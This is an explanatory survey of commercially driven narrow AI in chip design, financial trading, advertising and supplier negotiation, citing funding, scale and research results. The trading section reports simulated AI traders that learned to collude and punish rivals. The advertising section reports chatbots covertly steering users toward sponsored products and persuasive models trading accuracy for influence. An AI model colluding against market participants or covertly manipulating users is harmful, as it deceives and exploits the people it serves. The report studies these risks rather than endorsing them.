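Placement is only a small part of chip design. Engineers spend about 60 percent of their time checking that a design works correctly and another 25 percent writing the code that describes the circuit, according to a report by the start-up ChipAgents cited in Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of the market. Many of the newest products therefore use language models to write and check designs.

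Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, collect more than 90 percent of the world's revenue from electronic design automation (EDA). Huxiu puts 2025 revenue at about $7.1 billion for Synopsys and $5.3 billion for Cadence. Synopsys has used reinforcement learning to optimise chips and also sells Copilot, an AI assistant for engineers (Synopsys, 2025). In July 2026 Synopsys and Nvidia introduced AI agents that can work on a design for long periods without supervision (Synopsys, 2026). Silicon Semiconductor's *Synopsys showcases NVIDIA collaboration* describes one that splits checking a chip into smaller tasks, gives them to specialised agents, and traces the causes of failures. According to *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), Cadence launched a rival product, the ChipStack AI Super Agent, in February 2026.

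Start-ups are raising money too:

- Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded, raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, less than two months after it launched (Hawley (2026), in *Ricursive Intelligence Secures $4B Valuation for AI-Driven Chip Design*).
- ChipAgents, whose agents write and check designs, raised $60 million in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*, puts its total funding at about $134 million.
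- Vinci, which uses AI to predict how chips will heat up and warp, raised $250 million in October at a valuation of $1.5 billion. It had only two pilot deployments with customers, according to Dina (2026), in *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation*, and wanted 20.

In smaller rounds, Architect Labs raised $24 million in June and Agentrys raised $24.5 million in August. These are large sums for young companies, though Isomorphic's November round was several times as large as all of them combined.

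The buyers are mostly chip companies. ChipAgents has customers at more than 120 of them, including Micron and MediaTek, which are also investors. Huxiu reports, from interviews with industry experts, that the chip maker Analog Devices pays ChipAgents a fixed $5 million a year plus a charge for usage, which could grow to about $20 million, roughly what Analog Devices spends with one of the large EDA companies. In an announcement by Synopsys (2026), Brian Amick, an executive at AMD, which designs processors and AI chips, credits Synopsys's AI with reducing design time.

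A shorter design cycle is worth a lot to these companies because it reduces labour costs and brings earlier sales. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the cost of designing a chip at $450 million to $500 million at 5 nanometres and $600 million to $650 million at 3 nanometres. Labour makes up 50 to 70 percent of that. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, so it has a reason to stress the expense. By these figures, labour for a 3-nanometre chip costs roughly $300 million to $455 million, and a tool that cut this by a fifth would save $60 million to $90 million per chip. A mistake that reaches the factory can delay a chip by months and cost more than $10 million to fix, so companies usually test a new tool for a year or more before relying on it.

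Chip design fits the investment rule well. A chip company keeps much of what it saves, so it can afford to pay the toolmaker, which raises the share the toolmaker can capture. The chance of success is also fairly high, because software can check many of the results. As with protein structures, strong demand and good technical opportunities occur together, so one cannot tell from chip design which matters more.

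### A general model from a chip-design company

Ricursive also shows that demand for a specialised service can fund general capability. It trained a language model from scratch to power its chip-design platform, then released a general-purpose version, Ripple-65B Preview, for anyone to download. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports a score of 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests whether AI agents can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. That was the highest score of any American model available for download, just ahead of Reflection Beam, which scored 80.1 and is almost eight times as large.

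A chip-design agent has to write code, run engineering programs, read the results and fix mistakes. Those skills are useful in almost all software work, so training a model for chip design can also make it good at programming in general. Ricursive gives the full research and development cost as $32 million, a little over a tenth of what it raised in January. Its investors backed a chip-design company and also got a general model that competes with those of much larger developers. Similarly, the AI company DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer.

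Ricursive describes itself as an AI laboratory as well as a chip-design business, and it may have wanted a general model even without demand for chip design. Ripple therefore can't be attributed to that demand alone. Even so, the example makes it harder to sort spending into narrow and general AI.

In September 2026 OpenAI and Synopsys announced that they would develop GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model that operates Synopsys's design software, and share the revenue. Synopsys turned to a general AI company, whereas Ricursive built its own model, but customers want the specialised service in both cases. It is still uncertain whether general models will eventually make narrow ones unnecessary.

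### AI that improves its own chips

Better chips let developers train larger AI models and run more copies of them. If those models then help design the next chips, each improvement could speed up the one after it. In 2020, Mirhoseini and colleagues gave this as a motive for their work. Ricursive now wants to shorten the cycle. Goldie told Converge Digest that "closing the loop between AI and hardware" could "accelerate progress toward artificial superintelligence". Faster progress could leave less time to make powerful AI systems safe, so AI for chip design is a hazard-adjacent capability.

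AI already helps design some of the chips that AI models run on. Google runs its Gemini models on TPUs with AlphaChip layouts. In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom presented Jalapeño, a chip for running large language models. Huxiu reported that OpenAI's models explored possible designs and improved some of the arithmetic circuits, and that the project took about nine months from initial design to a factory-ready layout, compared with the usual 18 to 24.

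That comparison probably overstates the saving. According to AJC's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to design its own AI chips* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that work on a custom chip had begun more than a year earlier. If he meant the same project, at least 20 months passed between the start of work and the presentation. Broadcom's experience also helped, and engineers still used standard EDA software for the final checks, so nobody outside the project can say how much time the AI saved.

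No published study measures how much AI-assisted chip design has sped up AI research, or whether the resulting models became better at designing chips. The shorter wires in AlphaChip's layouts may have made TPUs somewhat more efficient, but Google has not published their effect on the cost or speed of training a model.

Manufacturing limits how fast the loop can run. A factory usually needs several months to turn a finished leading-edge design into chips, and the owner then has to test and install them. Suppose design takes 24 months and these later stages take 6. If AI made design ten times faster, the total would fall from 30 months to 8.4, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Companies also work on several generations of chips at once, so new chips might not appear 3.6 times as often. Faster design also doesn't increase the number of factories, although a better design can get more computing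 out of each chip.

Feedback is also slow. A change that looks good early on may turn out badly once software has placed the components and routed the wires, and Huxiu reports that finding this out can take days. Chip companies keep most real designs and manufacturing results private, which leaves AI developers short of training data.

The software that runs on the chips can improve much faster than the chips themselves, because improving it doesn't require manufacturing new ones. After Jalapeño chips came back from the factory, OpenAI's team used its coding agent, Codex, to rewrite some of the programs that run language models on them. For two important operations, the new versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts.

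## Financial trading

Trading firms build AI mainly for their own use. A drug-design company has to convince drug makers or investors that its system works, but a trading firm with better forecasts can profit from them at once and keep nearly all the gain. If commercial demand determines which specialised systems get built, trading should have some of the most expensive ones.

XTX Markets, a London company that the trader Alex Gerko founded in 2015, reveals more about its computers than most of its rivals. The company says its models forecast the prices of more than 53,000 financial instruments, including shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. It has 300 employees and trades about $250 billion a day.

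### From a forecast to a trade

Much of XTX's business is market making, which means always offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Suppose it offers to buy euros at $1.0999 and sell them at $1.1001. If one customer sells it a euro and another buys that euro, the firm earns $0.0002. But if the euro falls to $1.0990 before the buyer arrives, the firm loses money.

Forecasts reduce this risk. If a model predicts that the euro will rise by $0.0002 over the next few minutes, the firm can raise both quotes by that amount, which makes it more likely to buy before the rise and less likely to sell too cheaply. If the firm already holds too many euros, it can lower both quotes to attract buyers. When the expected gain exceeds the cost of trading, it can also buy immediately at another firm's price.

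XTX Markets' *Our Market Making Principles* gives an average holding period of 5 minutes for major currencies and 16 minutes for emerging-market currencies. The company also supports "speed bumps", short delays that some exchanges impose on traders who accept quoted prices. These delays protect market makers from faster rivals, so XTX's support for them suggests that it depends more on good forecasts than on being the fastest.

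Forecasting prices well is hard because useful patterns are weak and change over time, and a large neural network can easily learn coincidences in old data that will never recur. XTX Markets' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026) compares finding a useful pattern to hearing a whisper in a hurricane, and Optiver, a Dutch market maker, describes the same problems. XTX began with traditional statistics, then moved to decision trees and later to modern neural networks, according to its job advertisement *HR & Facilities Manager*. Larger models and more data generally make XTX's forecasts more accurate, though with diminishing returns.

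### Why small gains pay for large computers

A hypothetical firm trades $100 billion a day, 250 days a year. After each trade the price moves up or down by 0.02 percent, so the firm gains or loses $200 on every $1 million traded. If its model predicts the direction correctly 51 percent of the time, the firm earns an average of 0.51 × $200 − 0.49 × $200, or $4 per million. At 52 percent it earns $8. One extra percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth $400,000 a day, or $100 million a year.

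If the better model needs another $60 million of computing a year, the firm comes out $40 million ahead. A rival with a tenth of the trading volume would gain only $10 million from the same model and lose $50 million overall. The break-even volume is $60 billion a day. The example leaves out trading fees and the tendency of large orders to move prices against the trader, but it shows why the biggest firms can justify the most computing, since training a model costs about the same however much money a firm trades with it.

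XTX's actual margins are also thin. Chmiel (2026), in *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*, adds up the accounts of its three main British companies and finds a profit after tax of £1.71 billion, a third more than in 2024 and roughly $36 for every $1 million traded. The headline revenue figure is less reliable because one of the companies charges its affiliates for technology, so the total may count some revenue twice.

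XTX Markets started with a couple of desktop computers, according to its *TernFS* (2025). It now has more than 25,000 GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models, and over an exabyte (a million terabytes) of storage. On 24 November 2026 it opened its first data centre in Kajaani, Finland, with 22.5 megawatts of power for computing equipment. LeapRate's *XTX Markets Opens Finland Data Centre* (2026) reports that XTX has spent more than €400 million on construction there. A second building is due in 2027 and a third, for which XTX has not yet secured electricity, in 2028.

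### An expensive race

Other trading firms are spending even more. McMurray, in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, writes that Jane Street, an American market maker, has signed two cloud-computing contracts reportedly worth $19 billion in total. 杨, in *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, reports that the firm also wants another 100 to 200 megawatts of its own data-center capacity, partly to train models that forecast prices. Sen (2026) of Reuters puts Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue at a record $39.6 billion.

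Two more firms help show that computing and profit are only loosely related. Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record 40bn trading haul* (2026) gives the 2025 revenue of Hudson River Trading, another American firm. Hedgeweek's *London quant fund Quadrature generates $8.7bn in trading profits* covers Quadrature, which has 246 employees and invests only its founders' money.

| Firm | GPUs, by its own description | Annual result |
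|---|---|---|
| XTX Markets | Over 25,000 | £1.71 billion profit after tax |
| Jane Street | "Tens of thousands" | $39.6 billion trading revenue |
| Hudson River Trading | No number given | About $12.3 billion trading revenue |
| Quadrature | 2,000 | $8.7 billion trading profits |

The results aren't directly comparable, since XTX's figure is after costs and tax. Tax bills allow a fairer comparison between the two London firms. Quadrature paid more than £1.14 billion in British corporation tax, about twice the £580 million that City AM calculated for XTX in *Alex Gerko’s XTX paid more than £500m in corporation tax in 2025* (2026). Quadrature had less than a tenth as many GPUs. But its business is different, since it holds its positions for hours or days, and more computing might still improve either firm's forecasts.

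Spending on AI doesn't guarantee growth. Hudson River is spending $1 billion on AI, including a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain, but its revenue and income in the third quarter of 2026 were about the same as a year earlier (Butcher, in *Data centre spending is coming for pay at hedge funds*). One reason may be that its competitors are improving too, since each firm loses much of its gain if every firm's forecasts get better together.

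This race has some benefit to society, because competition between market makers narrows the gap between buying and selling prices, which saves money for pension funds and other investors. But some of the firms' income is just a transfer. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied races on the London Stock Exchange to trade on outdated prices before the traders who posted them could withdraw them. They estimated that such races cost investors about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The study concerns speed rather than forecasting, and nobody has published a similar estimate for XTX's kind of model.

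### Are the models superhuman?

No person could keep 53,000 price forecasts up to date. XTX handled about 7.6 percent of the spot currency market in 2017 with 78 employees and no human traders, according to ForexLive's *XTX Markets is making some bold claims*. The systems are superhuman in how many prices they follow and how quickly they respond.

It is much harder to know whether trading firms' models would beat an expert who had time to study a single price. A trading equivalent of CASP, the protein-prediction contest, would require firms, and human traders with the same information, to submit forecasts before prices moved. No firm has much reason to enter, because a forecast loses its value once rivals can see it. Jane Street and Optiver have both run public forecasting competitions with disguised market data, but outsiders don't know how the firms' own models would have scored.

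Profit is a poor substitute for such a test because it also depends on how much money a firm can trade with, how sharply prices are moving and what else the firm owns. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reports that private investments added about $830 million to Jane Street's trading revenue in one quarter, roughly 12 percent of the total. Most of that came from a stake in Anthropic, and a rise in an AI company's share price is not evidence that a currency forecast was accurate.

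This secrecy makes it difficult to count narrow systems. Companies that sell commercial negotiation software have to tell customers what it can do, whereas a trading firm benefits from keeping quiet. A survey based on scientific papers and benchmarks would miss most of the trading industry and give too much weight to fields such as protein structure, where builders publish. XTX's accounts, chip purchases and power connections show that it has built something very large, but not how well it works. Governments may also have secret systems for diplomacy or treaty inspection, and a small system would leave few such traces. The lack of public examples in those fields is therefore only moderate evidence that nobody has built such systems.

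### How High-Flyer produced DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015, started trading with neural networks in 2016. Its need for computing grew quickly, and by 2021 it was building Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, at a reported cost of 1 billion yuan (around $155 million). In April 2023 it announced a laboratory to pursue artificial general intelligence, separate from its trading business, and that July the laboratory became a company, DeepSeek.

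High-Flyer gave DeepSeek money, access to its cluster and engineers who knew how to run thousands of GPUs cheaply. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and estimated that the final training run, on 2,048 GPUs, cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. A month later it released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

Demand for trading forecasts explains why High-Flyer had the computers, but not why Liang used them for a general model. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that venture investors were wary of funding research because they needed a way to cash out. High-Flyer's profits let him fund DeepSeek without them, whereas Ricursive relied on outside investors.

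Other trading firms could also develop general AI, as the hedge fund behind DeepSeek did. XTX has about twelve times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used for V3's final training run, though leading developers now train on far larger clusters. Trading firms also invest in general AI developers, as Jane Street has in Anthropic. Their owners can also spend trading profits on public goods. XTX has committed more than £400 million to charity since 2020, with a focus on mathematics.

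### Collusion and market stability

A more direct danger is that trading programs could learn to cooperate against everyone else. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested this in a simulated market where several traders know what an asset is worth and choose how much to buy or sell. Large orders move the price and reduce every trader's profit, so the traders would earn the most as a group by keeping their orders small, but each can gain by trading more than the others.

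The researchers gave these decisions to programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to hold back and earned more than they would have under competition.

When there was little random trading by others, the programs learned to punish cheating. An unusual price revealed that someone had traded too aggressively, and the programs responded by trading aggressively themselves, which removed the benefit of cheating. When random trading was heavy, prices no longer revealed cheating, but the programs still avoided aggressive trading. If an aggressive order lost money through bad luck, a program lowered its estimate of such orders and stopped trying them, so it never corrected the estimate. Dou and colleagues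 call this "artificial stupidity". Both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

Collusion of this sort doesn't require a superhuman system, and the programs that colluded through bad learning arguably did so because they weren't capable enough. It would also be difficult to prosecute, because competition law usually requires an agreement. But the simulation used a few similar programs in a stable market, while real firms use different models in markets that keep changing. The best evidence from a real market comes from Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. No comparable study has shown AI traders colluding in a financial market.

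Besides collusion, regulators worry that many firms will react to bad news in the same way. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of similar models could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked good data. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's regulators for waiting to see what happened and called for AI-specific stress tests.

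The cost of computing adds to the problem. XTX Markets suggests that only a very small number of firms may be able to compete on the main exchanges. That would make markets fragile, because if one firm stopped quoting prices during a panic, fewer others could take its place. According to *MIFIDPRU Disclosures* (Sees, 2025), XTX limits the size of its orders and positions, and separate teams continuously monitor its models. Those controls protect XTX from its own mistakes, but they can't prevent several firms from selling at once.

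Past accidents give some idea of the damage AI trading systems could do. In 2012 faulty software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes and nearly destroyed it. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent during the day and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Both accidents involved automation simpler than AI. AI could cause a worse one, particularly if a crash forced heavily indebted funds or banks to sell. A financial crisis can put millions of people out of work. But exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, and central banks can lend to firms that run short of cash.

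That is still far from a catastrophe on the scale of an engineered pandemic. A model that forecasts the euro five minutes ahead doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Trading firms have spent billions on AI, far more than Urbina's team spent to show that a drug-discovery model could propose nerve agents. The danger of a narrow system depends much more on its task than on its budget. The most worrying result of trading firms' spending so far may be the general models it has helped to fund.

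## Advertising

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds AI to decide which advertisements each user sees. Like a trading firm, it uses its models itself and keeps the extra income. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), Meta earned $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 98 percent of its revenue, and more than Jane Street earned from trading in all of 2025.

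### From millions of ads to one

When someone opens Instagram, Meta has a fraction of a second to choose from tens of millions of ads. Its best models are too slow to consider them all, so a quicker system first cuts them to a few thousand. Meta introduced the current version, Andromeda, in December 2024 (Meta, 2024). It sorts ads into groups and subgroups and searches only the most promising ones.

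If 27 million ads were divided into 300 groups, each with 300 subgroups of 300 ads, Andromeda could score the 300 groups, keep the best ten, score the 3,000 subgroups inside those, and again keep the best ten. This would leave 3,000 ads and take 3,300 estimates instead of 27 million. However, a good ad in a rejected group cannot appear. Meta reported that Andromeda improved recall, the share of suitable ads that reach the shortlist, by 6 percent. It also reported an 8 percent improvement in ad quality in the parts of the system it selected for comparison.

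Larger models then predict how likely the person is to click on each shortlisted ad or buy the product. Many of them learn from an even larger model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). Meta trains GEM on how people respond to ads and ordinary posts (Meta, 2025). Users interact with ads billions of times a day but seldom click or buy, so only a small part of this data is very informative. GEM would be too slow and expensive to run for every ad, so Meta uses its predictions to train hundreds of smaller models.

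In August, Meta (2026) described another way to save time. One model reads thousands of a user's past actions in advance and stores a summary. When the user opens the app, a faster model combines the summary with recent activity and the shortlisted ads. Meta can therefore enlarge the first model without making users wait longer.

Meta makes the final choice of ad through an auction. It roughly multiplies what an advertiser would pay for a sale by the predicted chance of one, then adds a score for the ad's quality. Leaving quality aside, a furniture shop that bids $20 with a 0.5 percent chance of a sale has an expected value of 10 cents. A bookshop that bids $4 with a 4 percent chance has an expected value of 16 cents, so it wins. If the model wrongly predicted a 2 percent chance for the bookshop, its expected value would be calculated as 8 cents, and the furniture shop would win with the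 less valuable ad.

Meta measures its progress in conversions, which are purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants. It credited GEM with 5 percent more conversions on Instagram and 3 percent more on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2026 it reported gains of 6 percent on Instagram and 3 percent on Facebook from its work on user histories together with other model changes. The two sets of figures may overlap, so they can't be added. Some of the buyers would have bought the product without seeing the ad.

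### Why Meta builds its own models

Small improvements are worth a lot at this scale. A better model that raised Meta's advertising revenue by 1 percent would add about $2.5 billion a year, roughly a third of the $7.7 billion that Isomorphic raised in its three funding rounds.

Meta also finds out quickly whether a model works. People click on an ad within seconds or not at all, and many purchases follow soon afterwards. Engineers can compare two models by giving them to randomly chosen groups of users, whereas a drug company may wait years for trial results. In the investment rule, quick tests raise p and lower C, because engineers can drop a bad idea before spending much on it. Meta has also found that performance improves by a similar amount each time it multiplies the amount of computation by a given factor, so it can estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it.

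General models can't easily replace these systems. Meta trains GEM on several thousand GPUs and quadrupled the computing used to train it in a year (Meta, 2026). Its engineers borrowed methods from language models but found that the software for those models did not transfer directly. For example, one user's history may have a few hundred entries and another's tens of thousands. Standard software pads them all to the same length, which could waste half the computing, so Meta wrote its own software.

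Meta does not publish how much it spends on its advertising models. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports company-wide capital spending of $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion over the full year. Much of this spending is for general AI, including Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, which it released in October. Advertising revenue had earlier helped pay for research with no obvious advertising use, such as Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

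The spending exceeded incoming cash by $2.1 billion that quarter. Meta (2026) also reported that operating income fell 37 percent to $13 billion. The fall was due to a $10 billion settlement with American state attorneys general over the safety of young users, and operating income would have risen without it.

Meta's revenue is a poor measure of its models' value to society. If an ad helps someone discover a useful product, the buyer, the seller and Meta all gain. If it only moves a sale from one shop to a similar one, Meta earns the same but society gains little. As in trading, the capturable share can then exceed 1, and a company may invest more in prediction than the benefits to society justify.

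### Choosing a message and writing one

Meta's models are superhuman in scale, since no team of people could choose from millions of ads for each of billions of users. Nobody has published a test of whether they choose better than a person who knows the user well. A model can also succeed without changing anyone's mind, for example by showing tents to someone who already plans to go camping.

Writing a persuasive message is a separate skill, and Meta has paid to develop some of it. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a small language model that rewrites advertisers' text. Using past ads that differed only in wording, Meta's researchers trained one model to predict which wording would attract more clicks, then used that model's scores to train AdLlama.

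In a ten-week test in early 2024, nearly 35,000 American advertisers received suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, a relative gain of 6.7 percent. The test compared two AI models, so it doesn't show that AdLlama beats human copywriters, and a click is weak evidence that someone has changed their mind.

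### Experiments on persuasion

The best evidence that AI can change minds comes from experiments with general models. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, such as age and gender, it was more persuasive than humans in 64.4 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. After correcting a calculation error, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, no longer found a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them, although news reports often credited the details for the result.

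A much larger study also found little benefit from personal details. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point, on average, on a 100-point scale of agreement. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62 percent of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

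The same research group then tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, as well as professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

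| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coached debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters.

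In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results show superhuman persuasion on a stated measure, but the effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants were paid volunteers who typically chatted with a stranger for 10 to 14 minutes. Few people would give an advertiser that much time, and an experienced salesperson speaking face to face might do better than the canvassers did by text.

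AI systems that can persuade people could also be misused. A campaign or a fraudster could use one to hold thousands of persuasive conversations at once, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

### Did advertising pay for this skill?

Advertising money paid for Andromeda and GEM, but it played a much smaller part in the development of the persuasive models. The 2026 experiments used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which the researchers instructed to persuade. Advertising profits helped Google develop its model. But the most consistently persuasive model was Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, which earns its money by selling access to its models and said in early 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. Persuasiveness seems to be largely a by-product of making models knowledgeable and fluent, so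 models could become persuasive without any customer asking for it.

Advertisers can still use the skill, and chatbots are an obvious place for it. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a "last resort". OpenAI said it would label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says.

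Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book with the help of either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20 percent of people would have picked one by chance. Afterwards, they asked participants which books the system had promoted. The detection score is the average share of each participant's answers that were correct, with zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

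| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

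Replacing a search engine with a chatbot didn't significantly change which books people chose unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Labels didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. The chatbots praised sponsored books and added caveats to the others. The caveats were more closely associated with people's choices than the praise was. All five models tested had similar effects.

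The participants were choosing an inexpensive book at no cost to themselves, and most had little reason to resist a suggestion. People may be harder to steer when they are spending their own money on a car or a pension. The study also had no human salespeople, so it doesn't show that chatbots sell better than people. If OpenAI keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers as promised, its ads will be more like the neutral listings than the persuasive chatbot.

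A chatbot company that takes a share of each sale has a strong incentive to go further, because it earns more when its model persuades more people to buy. Sales would also give developers quick feedback on persuasion, which they have mostly lacked. They could train a chatbot on conversations that ended in a purchase, much as Meta trained AdLlama on clicks.

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study suggests that this could work. They trained a model to predict which replies would change people's opinions, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. No published evidence shows a company training a chatbot on its sales in this way, but a company with millions of shoppers would have far more data than the researchers did.

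## Negotiation and diplomacy

Companies already pay for software that negotiates on its own, while most of the AI in foreign ministries drafts, translates and answers routine questions. Both need similar negotiating skills, but they are very different buyers, so comparing them is a closer test of the claim about commercial demand than comparing drug design with diplomacy.

### Software that bargains with suppliers

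Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* reports that about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation, because hiring people to bargain with them would have cost more than it gained. Pactum, which launched in 2019, sells Walmart a chatbot that negotiates with these suppliers.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes how Walmart uses a chatbot to negotiate with suppliers. The buyers first decide what they want from a supplier and what they would give in return, such as earlier payment, a longer notice period or a chance to sell more products. The chatbot then presents options to a person at the supplier, who can make counteroffers. It can agree only to terms within limits the buyers set.

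A trade can leave both sides better off. Suppose a retailer can borrow at 5 percent a year and its supplier at 12 percent. Paying a $100,000 invoice 60 days early costs the retailer about $820 in interest and saves the supplier about $1,970, so any discount between those two figures benefits both. Software can look for trades like this in thousands of contracts that nobody had time to read.

Walmart's first trial of its negotiation chatbot covered 100 suppliers of things like shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of them, against a target of 20 percent, and saved an average of 1.5 percent, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference. Later figures are higher. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* reports agreements with 68 percent of suppliers and savings of 3 percent, while MIT Sloan Management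 Review reports average savings of 7 to 10 percent after Walmart extended the chatbot to larger suppliers and more countries. These figures cover different contracts and come largely from the companies themselves, so they don't show how much the software improved.

The savings also don't show that the chatbot bargains better than an expert. Many of these suppliers had never negotiated their terms before, so the savings are mostly measured against no negotiation. The chatbot is superhuman in scale, since it can run about 2,000 negotiations at once, but nobody seems to have published a test of it against skilled human buyers on the same contracts.

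### How much the market pays

Pactum, which makes bargaining software, raised $54 million in June 2025, bringing its total funding to more than $100 million (Pactum (2025)). It had over 50 large customers by then, and its largest deal was worth $140.5 million. The shipping company Maersk is both a customer and an investor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pactum raises $54M for its procurement automation platform* (2025). Pactum has raised a lot for a company of its kind, but much less than the $7.7 billion Isomorphic has raised to design drugs.

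The gain from each negotiation is small. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* reports more than 50,000 negotiations by one of its products and more than $21 million in discounts, or roughly $420 per negotiation. That would barely pay for a day of a professional buyer's time, which explains why companies didn't negotiate these contracts until software made it cheap.

The $420 doesn't include the value of paying suppliers later, which Pactum also sells. Pactum calculates that a company spending $1 billion a year frees about $27 million in cash by paying ten days later. But its suppliers have to wait for the same $27 million, and if they pay more to borrow than the customer does, the two sides together are worse off. As with some trading profits, part of what the customer pays for is a transfer from somebody else.

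Other companies are entering the market. Vertice (2026) says its software-purchasing agent has negotiated $500 million of spending in more than 4,000 negotiations, or about $125,000 each. Causa Prima raised $20 million in October for software in which the buyer's and supplier's agents settle payment terms with each other (Grigera Naón, *Startup Causa Prima raises $20 million to tackle billing disputes*, 2026). Docusign sells AI that checks whether companies receive the discounts in their signed contracts (PYMNTS, *Docusign’s AI Reads Signed Contracts to Find Missed Savings*, 2026).

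Most customers still limit what the software can do alone. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that a human expert at Maersk approves the final agreement. Walmart lets AI settle the terms for restocking some cheap, frequently purchased items without human approval.

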